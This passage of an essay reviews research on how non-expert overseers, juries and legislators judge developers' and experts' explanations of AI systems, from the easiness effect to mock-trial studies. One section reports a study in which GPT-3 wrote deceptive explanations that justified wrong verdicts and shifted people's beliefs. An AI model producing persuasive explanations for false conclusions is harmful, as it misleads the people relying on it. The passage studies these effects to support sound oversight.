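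A careful investor might not have done much better, because with only ten results a false story can easily fit as well as the truth. Still, the result suggests that asking whether an explanation fits the known facts is a poor way to detect slant. Barron and Fries also tried three changes to the set-up that might have protected investors, but none brought the average investor closer to the truth. Competition helped more, as advisers made less biased claims when they faced a rival story that fitted the record well.

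### Experts who drift towards their side

In all these theories, the speaker knows what he wants and plans accordingly. Forensic psychology provides some of the best evidence that people can favor one side without planning to. Experts on opposite sides of a court case often score the same offender differently, but this may be because lawyers hire experts who already agree with them.

Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013), in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, ruled out that explanation by assigning the experts to sides themselves. They paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to review offenders' files, and led some to believe they were working for the defence and others for the prosecution. According to Big Think, they all scored the same four files on two standard instruments, one for psychopathy and one for the risk that a sex offender will reoffend.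 Those who thought the prosecution had hired them tended to give higher scores than those who thought the defence had.

The differences were as large as 0.85 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average prosecution expert's score would then be higher than about 80% of the defence experts' scores. The drift was a group tendency, so it doesn't show that every expert was biased.

The experts were poor judges of their own bias. *Bias in the Court*, an article in Pacific Standard, reports that when the experts were asked who was most vulnerable to it, they typically named people in the opposite kind of job from their own. So an engineer's sincere assurance that nobody influenced his assessment is weak evidence that his assessment was independent.

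These experts had a short assignment and a fee. A developer's employees may have years of work and a lot of their own money in the company, and they often choose the measure as well as assign the score, so one would expect them to lean at least as far toward their own side. Nobody has shown this by running the same experiment on AI engineers, and engineers have the advantage of sometimes seeing their systems fail. Palo Alto University's *Adversarial Allegiance May Be More Likely When Evidence Is Flawed* reports on research suggesting that experts lean further when the evidence is poor. Much of the evidence about how a language model will behave in untried situations is poor.

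The finding applies to critics too. A researcher hired by a campaign group to assess a model has a side, and so does an expert who has spent ten years predicting that the technology would cause a disaster or come to nothing.

### Which way the interest points

Developers usually want to reassure listeners who can restrict a product or award damages. But a company benefits when potential investors, or customers who want to replace expensive staff, think its system is more powerful than it is. Warnings can also create that impression, because calling a system too dangerous to release implies that it is very capable.

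Raising alarm can also help a company get rules that suit it. Suppose a proposed licence would cost every developer $20 million a year. That is 0.2% of revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion, and 40% for one that takes in $50 million. If the licence drove out the smaller company, the larger one might benefit, which could give it a reason to describe the dangers vividly. It might also be right about them. When OpenAI and Anthropic briefed congressional staff in April 2026 on the dangers of their own models, they could have had commercial reasons, honest concern or both, and we can't tell which from the briefing alone.

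An overseer should therefore work out which decision a speaker wants from her before she decides which way to correct what she is told. If she always assumes the danger is greater than a company says, her estimate will be even less accurate when the company has already exaggerated the danger.

Comparing what a company tells different audiences can help. Say a company wants regulators to think its system is 0.05 less powerful than it is, and investors to think it is 0.05 more powerful, on the same scale from 0 to 1. If it speaks to each audience privately, it has a reason to distort the truth both times. If it must make one public statement that both audiences believe, and it cares equally about both, its best choice is the truth. Overstating the system's power by 0.02 would bring investors to within 0.03 of where the company wants them but leave regulators 0.07 away, raising the sum of the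 squared distances from 0.0050 to 0.0058. A committee can get some of the benefit of a public statement by reading what the company has told its investors. This method fails when the company wants to mislead both audiences in the same direction, such as when it wants investors and legislators alike to believe that its product is about to transform the economy.

### What holds a developer back

Concern for reputation is the most obvious restraint on slanted explanations. If a slanted explanation is worth $10 million to a company and exposure would cost it $100 million in lost trust, slanting pays only if the chance of exposure is below 10%. An outright lie about something in the company's records may well carry a higher chance than that, but a true, flattering figure given to people who can't interpret it is probably much less likely to be exposed, and the company can defend the figure as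 correct.

A slanted explanation is more likely to be exposed when the developer and overseer deal with each other repeatedly, provided the overseer learns how earlier statements turned out. The receivers in Jin and colleagues' experiment needed such feedback to become suspicious enough. An agency that deals with the same company every month can collect it, but a jury hears only one case, and a committee may have new members and staff by the time a prediction fails.

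Employees can often spot a slanted account that outsiders would miss, and some will object. This is a strong check inside a company whose managers listen. But it works slowly for overseers outside the company, particularly if the people who know most also own shares. The House Democrats, for example, learned only from the press that two OpenAI employees had warned about poor monitoring.

Penalties can discourage lying, but their effect on slant depends on what the law counts as misleading. If it punishes only false statements, a developer who wants to influence a decision has a strong incentive to switch to true statements that have the same effect. Penalizing omissions would prevent some of this, but companies might then disclose hundreds of figures to be safe, which would make the important one hard to find.

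## Why do simple explanations convince people who cannot check them?

Overseers who can't check a developer's explanation have to judge it by other signs, such as how easily they followed it, how well they now feel they understand the system, and whether the speaker seems to know the subject. These signs have some value, but a misleading explanation can often show them just as well as a faithful one. Psychologists have studied several of them, mostly by giving short texts to students and paid online participants.

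### Easy to read, easy to believe

In *The seduction of easiness*, Scharrer, Bromme and colleagues (2012) gave non-experts short texts arguing for medical claims. Some versions kept the technical terms and others replaced them with familiar words, but all dealt with the same complex question. After reading the easy versions, people agreed more with the claims, trusted their own judgment more and felt less need to ask an expert. Psychologists call this the easiness effect.

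The effect also appears with ordinary journalism. *Accessible science reporting can foster overconfidence in readers* (Fradera, 2017) describes a later experiment by Scharrer's group in which 73 German adults advised a hypothetical friend on health questions, such as whether eating chillies lowers blood pressure. They read real articles, some from the popular press and some from digests for medical experts, without knowing where each had appeared. They found both kinds credible, but after reading the press articles they agreed more with the claims and were less likely to say they needed an expert.

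Psychologists have two main explanations for why simple text convinces non-experts. Readers may assume a subject is simple because the text about it is, or the ease of reading may make a statement feel familiar and therefore true. The first mistake is easy to make about AI, because a non-expert can follow a two-sentence description of a language model even though the engineers who built it can't fully predict what it will do.

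Warning readers that a topic is complex or that a claim is controversial weakens the persuasive advantage of easy texts but does not remove it, according to experiments reviewed in *Information Easiness Affects Non-experts’ Evaluation of Scientific Claims* (Scharrer, Bromme and Stadtler, 2021). Easy texts had this advantage even when the source was obviously not credible. The paper also reports a new experiment with 43 German students who firmly believed that humans are causing climate change. Easy texts were more persuasive only when they supported what the students already believed. If the same is true of AI, a legislator who thinks the industry is reckless will be most vulnerable to a simple story of disaster, and one who thinks the fears are overblown will be most vulnerable to a simple reassurance. The evidence for this prediction is limited, because the experiment tested only 43 students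 with the same view on one topic.

*A new dimension of simplified science communication* (Salzmann, Walther and Kaspar, 2025) tested animated videos on 179 students. Half the videos used the wording of a scientific abstract and half used a plain-language summary of the same study. On a scale from 1 to 7, viewers rated the plain versions as more credible (5.16 against 4.56) and were more confident that they could evaluate the study (3.52 against 3.11). They were not significantly more willing to make a decision without further information. Some students first watched a four-and-a-half-minute video that explained this pattern, known as the easiness effect, and how to resist it, but the video made no measurable difference.

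Even after the plain videos, average confidence stayed below the middle of the scale, so these viewers hardly thought of themselves as experts. The effect on credibility may also be less dependable than the smaller studies suggest. In *Indicators of trustworthiness in lay-friendly research summaries* (Jonas, Kerwer and colleagues, 2023), 1,467 lay readers judged short summaries that varied in easiness and in how scientific the writing sounded. Easiness had no influence on trust, while a scientific style increased it. This experiment was much larger than the others, and the researchers preregistered it, committing to a plan in advance. However, it measured trust in the text and its author, so it doesn't show whether easy texts make readers overrate their own judgment.

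### Why jargon is no remedy

Plain language improves real understanding, so overseers would lose something if they were given only technical documents, even though those at least remind them of what they don't know. In an experiment with 166 people, *Straight From the Scientist’s Mouth* compared plain-language summaries of psychology papers with the ordinary abstracts. Readers of the plain versions understood the findings more accurately. They also found them more credible and felt more confident about making a decision, so the benefit came with the risk of being too easily convinced. Sauerland (2024) reviewed 171 publications on written science communication, and avoiding jargon is among the strategies the review identified.

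Jargon can also persuade people who don't understand it, as the result on scientific style suggests. The plain sentence about the benefit-claims program, which begins "It catches 3 frauds in 10", means exactly the same as "recall 0.30, precision 0.375". The technical version would probably make a committee member less sure of herself, which is appropriate, but it wouldn't give her the information she needs. If the plain version makes her more confident because she has understood something true, that isn't a bias. However, "right on 97.6% of claims" is just as easy to read and could mislead her.

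### Feeling that one understands

People overestimate their understanding of how things work even when nobody is trying to persuade them. The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named this the illusion of explanatory depth in 2002. They asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets, explain each one step by step in writing, and then rate themselves again. The ratings fell because trying to explain the devices had exposed gaps that people hadn't noticed. Ratings for knowledge of facts or procedures, such as a country's capital or how to bake biscuits, fell much less.

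Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, found that trying to explain one phenomenon can show people that they understand an unrelated one less well than they thought. So a legislator could correct some of her overconfidence by trying to write down how an AI system reaches its output. She would then know that she doesn't understand the system, but not whether the developer has described it fairly.

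Other people's knowledge can affect this feeling too. In *Your Understanding Is My Understanding*, Steven Sloman and Nathaniel Rabb had people read short reports of invented discoveries such as glowing rocks. Some reports said that scientists understood the phenomenon and others said that they did not, but none explained it. According to Brown University (2016), people rated their own understanding at 2.42 out of 7 when the report said scientists understood it, and at 1.79 when it said they didn't. Sloman and Rabb take this as evidence for a "community of knowledge", in which people fail to separate what they know from what others know.

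Access to the knowledge affected the ratings. In a second experiment, with 106 people, ratings averaged 1.93 when scientists understood the phenomenon, 1.63 when they didn't, and 1.77 when they understood it but the government was keeping the explanation secret. Chan, of Peking University, also found the basic effect in China, for both economic and natural phenomena.

Jones and Haga (2025), in *You Understand, So I Understand*, replicated it with 291 Americans eligible for jury service, using reports about humming stalactites and rocks that melt in water. Readers who learned that scientists understood the phenomenon also believed in it more, trusted the source more, and felt better able to explain it. They were also more likely to say they had received an explanation. Jones and Haga take that difference as a sign that readers had not misread the reports, but it could also mean that some readers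 remembered the statement that "scientists have thoroughly explained" the phenomenon as an explanation.

Jones and Haga then ran the experiment with 396 participants, using an imaginary court hearing. A forensic psychologist had used an invented technique, "Cognitive Intent Imaging", to judge whether a defendant had acted intentionally. In one version the psychologist understood the science behind the technique and could explain it, and in the other he could not. Neither version contained the explanation.

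| Average rating by participants | Expert understands the technique | Expert does not |
|---|---|---|
| Own understanding of the technique (1 to 5) | 2.07 | 1.52 |
| Trust in the technique (1 to 5) | 2.05 | 1.55 |
| Weight given to the technique (0 to 100) | 40 | 23 |
| Weight given to the expert's testimony (0 to 100) | 47 | 32 |

Participants also agreed with the expert's opinion more often when he understood the technique, although 61% of the whole sample disagreed with him. It made no significant difference whether he had one year of experience or more than fifteen.

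It is reasonable to give less weight to a witness who admits that he doesn't understand his own method, though Jones and Haga acknowledge that a real expert is unlikely to admit this on the stand. The first row of the table shows the participants' mistake, because they had learned equally little about the technique in both versions.

*The Contagious Sense of Understanding Effect* added a condition missing from the studies by Sloman and Rabb and by Jones and Haga, in which people heard nothing about what experts knew. Its three experiments had 1,080 participants and used policy proposals as well as scientific phenomena. Compared with people who heard nothing, those told that experts did not understand something rated their own understanding lower, while those told that experts did understand it gave about the same ratings. The effect therefore seems to come from contagious ignorance rather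 than contagious understanding.

A developer who assures a committee that "our engineers understand this system" may do little to make the members feel they understand it better. But a developer who admits that nobody can predict how the system will behave in untried situations will probably make them feel they understand it less, and they will be right to feel that way. A company can therefore keep them overconfident by leaving out that admission. An overseer could ask what the developer's own engineers don't understand, as Casar and his colleagues did in the last of their 23 questions.

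### Detail that explains nothing

An explanation can also gain appeal from scientific detail that adds nothing to its logic. Deena Weisberg and colleagues showed this in *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* (2008). Their participants read about psychological findings, for example that people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. Each finding came with a good explanation or a bad one, and the bad ones mostly restated the finding. Half the explanations also mentioned brain scans or brain regions that were irrelevant to the argument.

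Ordinary adults found explanations more satisfying when they included neuroscience, and it made the biggest difference to bad explanations. Students on an introductory neuroscience course reacted similarly, but experts did not. So a little technical education may not protect an overseer from this effect, although expertise probably does.

Later experiments supported the result for text but not for images. Diego Fernandez-Duque and colleagues found in 2015 that people rated explanations more highly when they included irrelevant neuroscience, but adding a brain image had no further effect. Robert Michael and colleagues had already found, in ten experiments with nearly 2,000 people, that brain images did little or nothing to persuade, contrary to an influential earlier report.

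This appeal extends beyond references to the brain. In 2016, Emily Hopkins, Weisberg and Jordan Taylor tested several sciences and found that people generally preferred explanations that referred to a more basic science, such as chemistry in an explanation of biology, even when the reference was irrelevant. They called this a "reductive allure". Accounts of AI can easily have the same allure. "It's only multiplying numbers" is true of a language model and sounds like an explanation of why the model is harmless, but the same arithmetic produces the commands of an agent breaking into a computer. Likewise, a critic who stresses that a model contains billions of artificial "neurons" hasn't explained whether it is dangerous.

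### How much a metaphor moves people

In the best-known experiments on metaphor and policy, Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky had people read about rising crime in an invented city and propose a remedy (*Metaphors We Think With*, 2011). Some read that crime was a beast ravaging the city, and others that it was a virus. In one experiment, 71% of the "beast" readers proposed tougher enforcement, such as more police, compared with 54% of the "virus" readers, who were more likely to look for social causes. When asked what had influenced them, few people mentioned the metaphor, and most pointed to the crime statistics, which were the same in both versions.

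Gerard Steen and colleagues tried to confirm this in 2014 with four experiments. They added a version without a metaphor, and in two experiments they also recorded people's preferences before they read. Reading about crime made people favour enforcement more, whichever version they read, but the metaphor had no detectable effect. Thibodeau and Boroditsky replied in 2015 that public opinion on crime policy had shifted since their first studies and that the measurements had to allow for this. They again reported an effect of the metaphor.

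Given this disagreement, the 17-point difference looks like an optimistic estimate of one word's effect. A 2002 meta-analysis of research on metaphor and persuasion, by Pradeep Sopory and James Dillard, put metaphor's average advantage over literal language at a correlation of only 0.07. Even a small average effect could decide a close vote. Blanchette and Dunbar's memory experiments suggest that a metaphor can also mislead people by giving them a false belief about how the system works, even if it doesn't directly change their policy preferences. The crime studies didn't test for that, and their readers already had opinions about police and prisons. Most legislators know much less about language models than about crime, so a metaphor might influence them more.

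Experiments with metaphors for AI itself suggest that a metaphor can affect people differently before and after they use a system. In a 2020 study by Pranav Khadpe and colleagues, 260 people used a conversational assistant that, unknown to them, a human was operating. People rated the assistant higher when its description suggested low competence, such as a comparison to a toddler, than when it suggested high competence, presumably because the assistant then exceeded their expectations. But in a further study, people were more attracted to trying a system whose metaphor suggested high competence. Committee members are usually in the same position as people who haven't tried the system yet. They hear the flattering metaphor but may never have the disappointing experience that would correct it.

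In 2025, Myra Cheng and colleagues reported on more than 12,000 metaphors for AI collected from Americans over a year. People's metaphors helped predict how much they trusted AI and how willing they were to adopt it. The metaphors may not have caused the trust, since people who already trust AI may prefer friendly comparisons. The researchers also studied people as users of AI, and someone who is happy to use a chatbot may still want the government to regulate it strictly.

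### When the explanation is false

Unlike most of these experiments, the one in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) gave some participants explanations designed to justify wrong answers. In it, 589 Americans rated 20 statements, either news headlines or trivia, from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). An AI system then gave its verdict, which was sometimes wrong, and participants could revise their rating. Half of them saw only the verdict. The others also saw a reason, which the language model GPT-3 had produced by completing the sentence "This is true because…" or "This is false because…".

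A wrong verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by an estimated 0.71 points, and adding a deceptive explanation raised it by another 0.32. For true headlines, the wrong verdict lowered belief by 1.72 points, and the explanation lowered it by another 0.72. The explanations made the deception more effective, but the verdict alone had more than twice the effect that they added.

Deceptive explanations also changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, possibly because honest explanations often agreed with what readers already thought. Similarly, an honest developer who confirms a committee's existing view would have little visible effect on that view.

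Readers had some protection against explanations with faulty logic. Danry and colleagues classed an explanation as logically valid if its being true would guarantee that the verdict was true. Invalid explanations were less effective than valid ones at making people believe false headlines, but not significantly less effective at making them doubt true ones. If a developer argues that a model is safe for hospitals because it passed a law exam, a lay overseer can notice without technical knowledge that the conclusion doesn't follow. But she can't use logic to fault "It is safe because it has never given a patient wrong advice, and never will", which is a valid argument whose premise may be false.

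People who rated themselves more knowledgeable about a headline's topic were slightly more likely to believe false headlines after a deceptive explanation. Danry and colleagues suggest overconfidence as the reason. However, participants rated their knowledge after seeing the AI's feedback, so believing a false explanation may have made them feel knowledgeable. The experiment didn't test what they actually knew, so real expertise could still help. A higher score on a test of reflective thinking made no significant difference. People who trusted the AI more were more easily misled when it gave a verdict without an explanation, but adding an explanation had about the same further effect regardless of trust.

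GPT-3 is several generations old, and the researchers selected its better explanations. Current models can write much more convincing ones, and a company's staff can use these models to draft and compare many versions before a hearing. The participants judged headlines alone, with no adviser to consult and no opponent to point out errors.

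## What does research on expert witnesses show?

Courts usually help an expert's listeners by letting the other side's lawyer question the expert and call an opposing one. In 1901 Learned Hand, a young lawyer who later became a celebrated American judge, pointed out that when two experts disagree, the court asks jurors to decide which of them is right, even though it needs experts because jurors lack the knowledge to settle technical questions themselves.

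Saks (2023) calls this the "expert dilemma". Judges face it too, since they are supposed to separate sound testimony from unsound without being scientists. Saks considers the usual solution, having jurors rely on a witness's credibility, "more of an illusion than a solution". Hand wanted neutral experts to advise the jury. He noted that earlier courts had either chosen jurors who knew the subject or consulted skilled advisers whose opinion they were free to reject.

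Psychologists have studied the dilemma mainly through mock trials, in which volunteers read, hear or watch a shortened case and give a verdict. The experimenter can change one feature of the testimony and keep the rest the same, which is impossible in a real trial.

### Credentials, clarity and charm

Cooper, Bennett and Sukel (1996), in *Complex Scientific Testimony*, showed 54 adults from around Princeton, New Jersey, an hour-long video of an invented trial. A worker claimed that PCBs, a family of industrial chemicals, had given him cancer. Both sides agreed that he had been exposed, so the only question was whether PCBs had caused his cancer. One expert for each side gave the only evidence on that question.

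The worker's expert appeared in four versions. He either had degrees from famous universities and 45 articles on cancer, or had studied at obscure colleges and published much less. He also either said in plain language that PCBs had caused liver disease in rats, mice and monkeys, or used technical terms such as "hepatomegaly" and "lymphoid atrophy". Four graduate students in molecular biology judged that the plain and technical testimony conveyed the same information. The company's expert always had strong credentials and spoke technically.

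| Average estimate of the probability that PCBs caused the cancer | Technical testimony | Plain testimony |
|---|---|---|
| Expert with impressive credentials | 96% | 53% |
| Expert with modest credentials | 49% | 70% |

Credentials made a large difference when the testimony was technical. When the testimony was plain, the expert with modest credentials did somewhat better, but that difference could easily have been due to chance. Cooper and colleagues conclude that jurors who can't follow an argument judge it by who is making it.

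The verdicts are weaker evidence than these estimates. Among people who heard technical testimony, 91% sided with the worker when his expert was eminent and 64% when he was not. The paper puts the probability of such a difference arising by chance at 0.001, but with groups of only 12 and 16 people, the same test gives about 0.18. Even the estimates come from a small experiment, with 54 people divided among four versions.

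The top row of the table shows that the eminent expert was far more convincing when he used jargon. This is surprising because plain wording made claims more convincing in the experiments on easy texts. Cooper and colleagues had not predicted the result, and suggest that people expect a distinguished scientist to be hard to follow and react badly when he isn't. Horowitz, Bordens and colleagues (2001) also found an advantage for technical language in *The Effects of Complexity on Jurors' Verdicts and Construction of Evidence*. Their 120 mock jurors favoured the plaintiffs when the evidence was clear and the experts presented it technically. So jargon may sometimes help a witness whom listeners already regard as an authority. An unknown author of a short text on a website has no such standing, which might explain why easy wording was more convincing in the experiments on easy texts.

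Credentials mattered less in more recent and much larger experiments. Gittings, Giffin and Salerno (2025), in *The Message or the Messenger*, ran three mock trials with a total of 1,853 people, based on the real case of a highway patrol officer accused of murdering a student. An expert testified that skin-cell DNA on the victim's car door matched the officer's. In each study, some people read that the expert had a doctorate and others read that the expert had only a bachelor's degree. The first two studies also varied whether the expert had handled the evidence personally, and the last two varied the expert's sex.

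A doctorate raised ratings of the expert's general expertise in all three studies but did not reliably affect verdicts. Only satisfaction with the explanation consistently predicted both the ratings and the verdicts. For each extra point on a seven-point satisfaction scale, the odds of a guilty vote were 1.4 to 1.9 times higher.

The mock jurors gave their verdict before they rated the explanation, so some may have called it satisfying because they already agreed with it, rather than agreeing because it was satisfying. The third study tested whether the explanation affected verdicts by giving half the participants a worse one, with the same conclusion and grounds but in a hesitant, casual style full of "like". The clearer version raised average satisfaction from 5.67 to 6.06 and increased ratings of expertise, but it had no significant overall effect on verdicts. Gittings and colleagues found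 a small indirect effect, in which the clearer version made the expert seem more knowledgeable and participants who saw the expert that way convicted more often. They suspect that a bigger difference between the explanations would have changed more verdicts.

The science was equally good in every version, so these studies can't show whether satisfaction helps people find the better evidence. *Likeability and Expert Persuasion* (Younan and Martire, 2021) varied both the quality of the evidence and the expert's manner. In two experiments, 456 people eligible for jury service considered a psychologist's evidence that a convicted murderer would be violent again. The good expert had interviewed the man for 15 hours, used a validated method and been over 90% accurate when tested. The poor expert had interviewed him for half an hour, altered the method and never had his accuracy tested. Each expert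 was either pleasant and modest or arrogant, and the arrogant version told the lawyers that their questions were redundant.

In the first experiment, the expert who gave good evidence scored 85 out of 100 for persuasiveness when likeable and 73 when not. The one who gave poor evidence scored 63 and 48. The quality of the evidence therefore mattered more than manner, but people still marked down good evidence from a disagreeable man. The second experiment added a neutral version of each expert. Arrogance lowered scores by about 12 points compared with the neutral version, while charm barely raised them. As a result, the arrogant expert with good evidence (69) scored hardly better than the charming one with poor evidence (67).

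Younan and Martire found no significant effect of quality or manner on the sentence people chose. In the first experiment, 39% of people who read good evidence chose death, compared with 25% of those who read poor evidence, but in the second experiment the shares were 27% and 26%. People can evidently tell that one expert is better than another without knowing how to use that in their decision.

### Do people notice bad science?

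The psychologist's evidence was easy to grade because its faults were explicit in the transcript, and most people can see that half an hour is less than 15 hours. Many flaws in research are harder to see because they are things the researcher failed to do.

A missing control group is the standard example. Suppose a developer reports that only 2% of attempts to bypass its safeguards succeeded. That figure doesn't show whether the safeguards work unless someone has made the same attempts on the model without them. If 2% succeed there too, the safeguards made no difference. Two other common flaws are a confound, where something else changed along with the thing being tested, and experimenter bias, where the people running the study know which result they want and may influence it.

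In 1993 the US Supreme Court, in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, made federal trial judges responsible for deciding whether scientific evidence is reliable enough for a jury to hear. The Association for Psychological Science's *Making Science Clear in Court* is the psychologist Margaret Kovera's account of her research, over much of her career, on whether judges can do this. In 2000 she and Bradley McAuliff asked judges about a workplace harassment case in which a psychologist wanted to testify about her own study of how sexually suggestive material affects men's behaviour. Some judges read about a sound study, while others read about a version with a missing control group, a confound or a risk of experimenter bias. The judges were as willing to admit the flawed versions as the sound one. In a later experiment, judges were likely to admit an intelligence assessment whether or not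 the test behind it was reliable.

Kovera and her colleagues gave the same harassment case to lawyers. Ninety-five per cent said they would ask the judge to exclude the study, however good it was. They also planned to question the study's design as often when it was sound as when it was flawed. An opposing lawyer's objection is poor evidence that a study is flawed, because a competent lawyer would have objected anyway. The same is probably true of a company's objections to a critical report, or a campaigner's objections to a company's safety test.

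Jurors in several of these experiments missed the same flaws. A missing control group may be the easiest flaw for them to spot. In *I Spy with My Little Eye*, McAuliff and Duckworth had 223 people read about a child abuse trial in which the defence's expert described his own study of children's memory. Participants rated the study lower when it had no control group, but not when it had a confound or experimenter bias. Even when people notice a flaw, it may not change their decision. In *How methodological cues shape trust in psychological research and legal judgements*, the quality of a study's methods had no detectable effect on judgements of guilt. According to the paper, this result should be interpreted cautiously because the cases were very short and contained no competing evidence.

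These results fit together reasonably well if non-experts can use information about quality when they are given it but often can't judge quality for themselves. The mock jurors in Younan and Martire's experiments read that a method was validated or that an expert's accuracy had never been tested, while the judges and jurors in Kovera's experiments had to infer the problem from a description of the study. An overseer reading a developer's summary of its safety tests is usually in the same position as Kovera's participants, because she has to notice a missing comparison herself unless somebody points it out.

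### Cross-examination

The Supreme Court expected cross-examination and opposing evidence to expose weak science that got past the judge. An experiment to test this has to distinguish what psychologists call general scepticism, which means trusting all evidence less, from sensitivity, which means trusting weak evidence less than strong evidence. Suppose an overseer gives a strong safety test a weight of 80 out of 100 and a weak one 70. If a critic persuades her to lower both by 30, she has become more sceptical but no better at telling them apart. If she leaves the strong test at 80 and lowers the weak one to 40, she has gained sensitivity. Only an experiment that includes both strong and weak evidence can show which happened.

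Thompson and Scurich (2019), in *How Cross‐Examination on Subjectivity and Bias Affects Jurors’ Evaluations of Forensic Science*, tested jurors at a county courthouse with a hypothetical case that depended on bite-mark evidence. In some versions, the prosecution's forensic dentist admitted under cross-examination that his conclusion was a subjective judgement. In some, he admitted knowing details of the case that he didn't need for the comparison and that might have biased him. Jurors found him less credible after either admission and were less likely to convict. The findings also suggest that a dentist could protect his credibility by working without the irrelevant information. If so, jurors were responding to the substance of his answers rather than just penalizing him for facing hostile questions.

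The dentist in the experiment admitted his weaknesses as soon as the lawyer asked. A real witness may deny them or explain at length why they don't matter. The questioner then needs to know enough to keep pressing.

Other experiments had mixed results. According to the Association for Psychological Science article, a scientifically informed cross-examination helped jurors recognize a missing control group. It did not help when a study's measure failed to capture what it was supposed to, or when a psychological test gave unreliable scores. Both problems are common in AI testing. For example, a developer might measure "honesty" with a quiz about facts, which a model could pass while misleading people about its own actions.

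In *Individual versus group decision making*, Salerno, Bottoms and Peter-Hagene (2017) compared two styles of cross-examination. They adapted the PCB trial for 192 students in 32 juries of six. One expert now relied on a good study, while the other relied on a study that had no control group, gave rats unrealistic doses of the chemical and had not passed peer review. The expert with the good study testified for the worker in half the trials and for the company in the other half. In every trial, the lawyers attacked both experts over their credentials, their fees and how often they testified for the same side. In half the trials, the lawyer cross-examining the expert with the flawed study also explained what was wrong with it. The students rated each expert's credibility from 1 to 6 before and after discussing the case.

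| What the cross-examination covered | When students gave the rating | Expert with the good study | Expert with the weak study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credentials, fees and past testimony only | Before discussion | 4.64 | 4.88 |
| | After discussion | 4.76 | 4.36 |
| Also the flaws in the weak study | Before discussion | 4.52 | 4.45 |
| | After discussion | 5.07 | 3.52 |

Before discussion, students in both groups gave the two experts nearly equal ratings. Among those who had heard about the flaws, discussion then increased sensitivity, widening the gap to about one and a half points, partly by raising the better expert's rating. Discussion widened the gap much less among students who had heard questioning only about money and credentials. Students who had said they disliked thinking hard about problems tended to become less accurate.

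Even so, only 13 of the 32 juries agreed on the verdict that the better study supported. The rest chose the other side or could not agree within half an hour. Jurors who favoured the better expert were more likely to persuade the others when a larger share of their comments concerned matters such as his credentials and fees. Salerno and colleagues suggest that these arguments reached people who hadn't followed the science. A group can thus reach the right answer partly for poor reasons, and the same arguments would presumably work for a juror who was wrong.

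### Opposing experts

An opposing expert should explain technical flaws better than a lawyer. In 2008 Lora Levett and Kovera tested this with a written trial transcript. The defence's expert relied on research that was either sound or flawed. The prosecution called no expert, one who gave standard opposing testimony, or one who criticised the defence expert's methods.

Mock jurors convicted more often when the prosecution had an expert, whether or not that expert discussed the methods and whether or not the research he opposed was sound. The jurors had become more sceptical of expert testimony in general, but no better at telling good research from bad. Levett and Kovera's later work, summarized in the Association for Psychological Science article, suggested that this happened because disagreement between the experts led jurors to doubt that other scientists accepted the research, and they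 then doubted both experts.

That inference is sensible when the disagreement is real, but anyone with enough money can pay an expert to disagree. Without finding an actual flaw, a company could use a paid expert to weaken a sound criticism of its product, or a campaign group could use one to weaken a sound safety test.

Another experiment, with 155 mock jurors, is weaker evidence against this than it first appears. A forensic witness overstated what a hair comparison could prove. Acquittals rose when a defence expert explained the method's limits, while a warning from the judge had no effect. But the hair evidence was invalid in every version, so the result could reflect general scepticism as easily as sensitivity to the quality of the evidence. Jurors might have discounted a sound DNA match just as much.

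Opposing experts may be more useful when they show jurors a study's flaws. The Association for Psychological Science article describes a 2015 experiment by Angela Jones and Kovera in which the opposing expert used a visual demonstration to explain how each flaw in a study undermined its conclusion. Jurors then did distinguish good research from bad. Kovera has used this sort of finding in her own work as a witness, and in one case persuaded a judge to let her use slides. One experiment is weak evidence for a general rule, but its result matches Salerno and colleagues' finding that jurors did better when somebody spelled out the flaws.

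### Experts who answer to the court

Judges in the United States can appoint their own experts, as Hand wanted, but seldom do. Court-appointed experts are attractive because experts drift towards the side that hires them. The best-known example comes from the litigation over silicone breast implants, in which thousands of women said the implants had caused immune system diseases. In 1996 Sam Pointer, the federal judge coordinating the cases, appointed a panel of four scientists from different fields. They reported two years later that the research did not show that implants caused these diseases, and a committee of the Institute of Medicine reached a similar conclusion in 1999.

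The panel seems to have got the science right, unlike some juries in earlier implant trials. But it took two years and had a large body of published research to draw on. A panel appointed to assess how a particular language model behaves would have much less published research to use, and many of the people who know most about such models work for a developer or used to. A neutral expert can also be wrong, and listeners may be slower to doubt an expert they know the court chose.

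Australian courts developed another method, concurrent evidence, which lawyers there call "hot-tubbing". The experts from both sides usually meet before the hearing and write a joint statement of what they agree and disagree about. They then give evidence together, answer the judge's questions and can question each other. The joint statement narrows the dispute before the non-expert judge considers it, and giving evidence together lets another expert respond immediately to a misleading answer. When Australia's Administrative Appeals Tribunal evaluated the method in 2005, most of its members who had used it were positive, and many said it made the experts' evidence easier to compare.

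Tribunal members' satisfaction with concurrent evidence doesn't show that it works, because a member can be satisfied with an exchange that led her to the wrong answer. A quick, confident expert may also have an advantage over a careful one when they testify side by side. Concurrent evidence is mainly for judges and tribunals sitting without a jury, who can interrupt and ask again, as a legislative committee can.

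### Real juries

Most of these experiments only loosely resemble a trial. Participants who spend 20 minutes reading a transcript miss the days of testimony in which a juror might work out what a control group is for. Many participants also decided alone, whereas juries deliberate, and Salerno and colleagues' results suggest that discussion can help a great deal. The 1996 PCB video had no cross-examination. Mock jurors' verdicts have no real consequences, so some participants may have tried less hard than they would in court.

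Studies of real juries are more encouraging. In *The American Jury* (1966), Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel asked judges in more than 3,500 criminal trials how they would have decided the case. The judge agreed with the jury 78% of the time, and disagreement was no more common when the judge thought the evidence was difficult. Shari Diamond and colleagues later filmed the deliberations of 50 civil juries in Arizona and found that jurors discussed the content of experts' testimony in some detail. In *Juries Judging Science*, Hans assesses how well juries handle scientific evidence by looking at deliberation as well as individual reasoning. That seems fairer, since one juror who understands a flaw can explain it to the others.

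This evidence also has limits. Agreement with the judge shows that jurors aren't erratic, but Kovera's experiments suggest that judges miss many of the same flaws. Cooper and colleagues cite interviews in which jurors from long civil trials called the evidence difficult but manageable, though they may have overrated their own understanding. Mock trials are artificial, but the main reason to keep using them is that researchers can build in a right answer, which they seldom know in a real trial.

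The studies suggest that jurors are attentive and try to judge the substance of expert testimony, but have trouble with flaws that nobody has explained to them. The critics' claim that jurors are too impressed by credentials depends heavily on one small experiment.

### From the courtroom to a hearing

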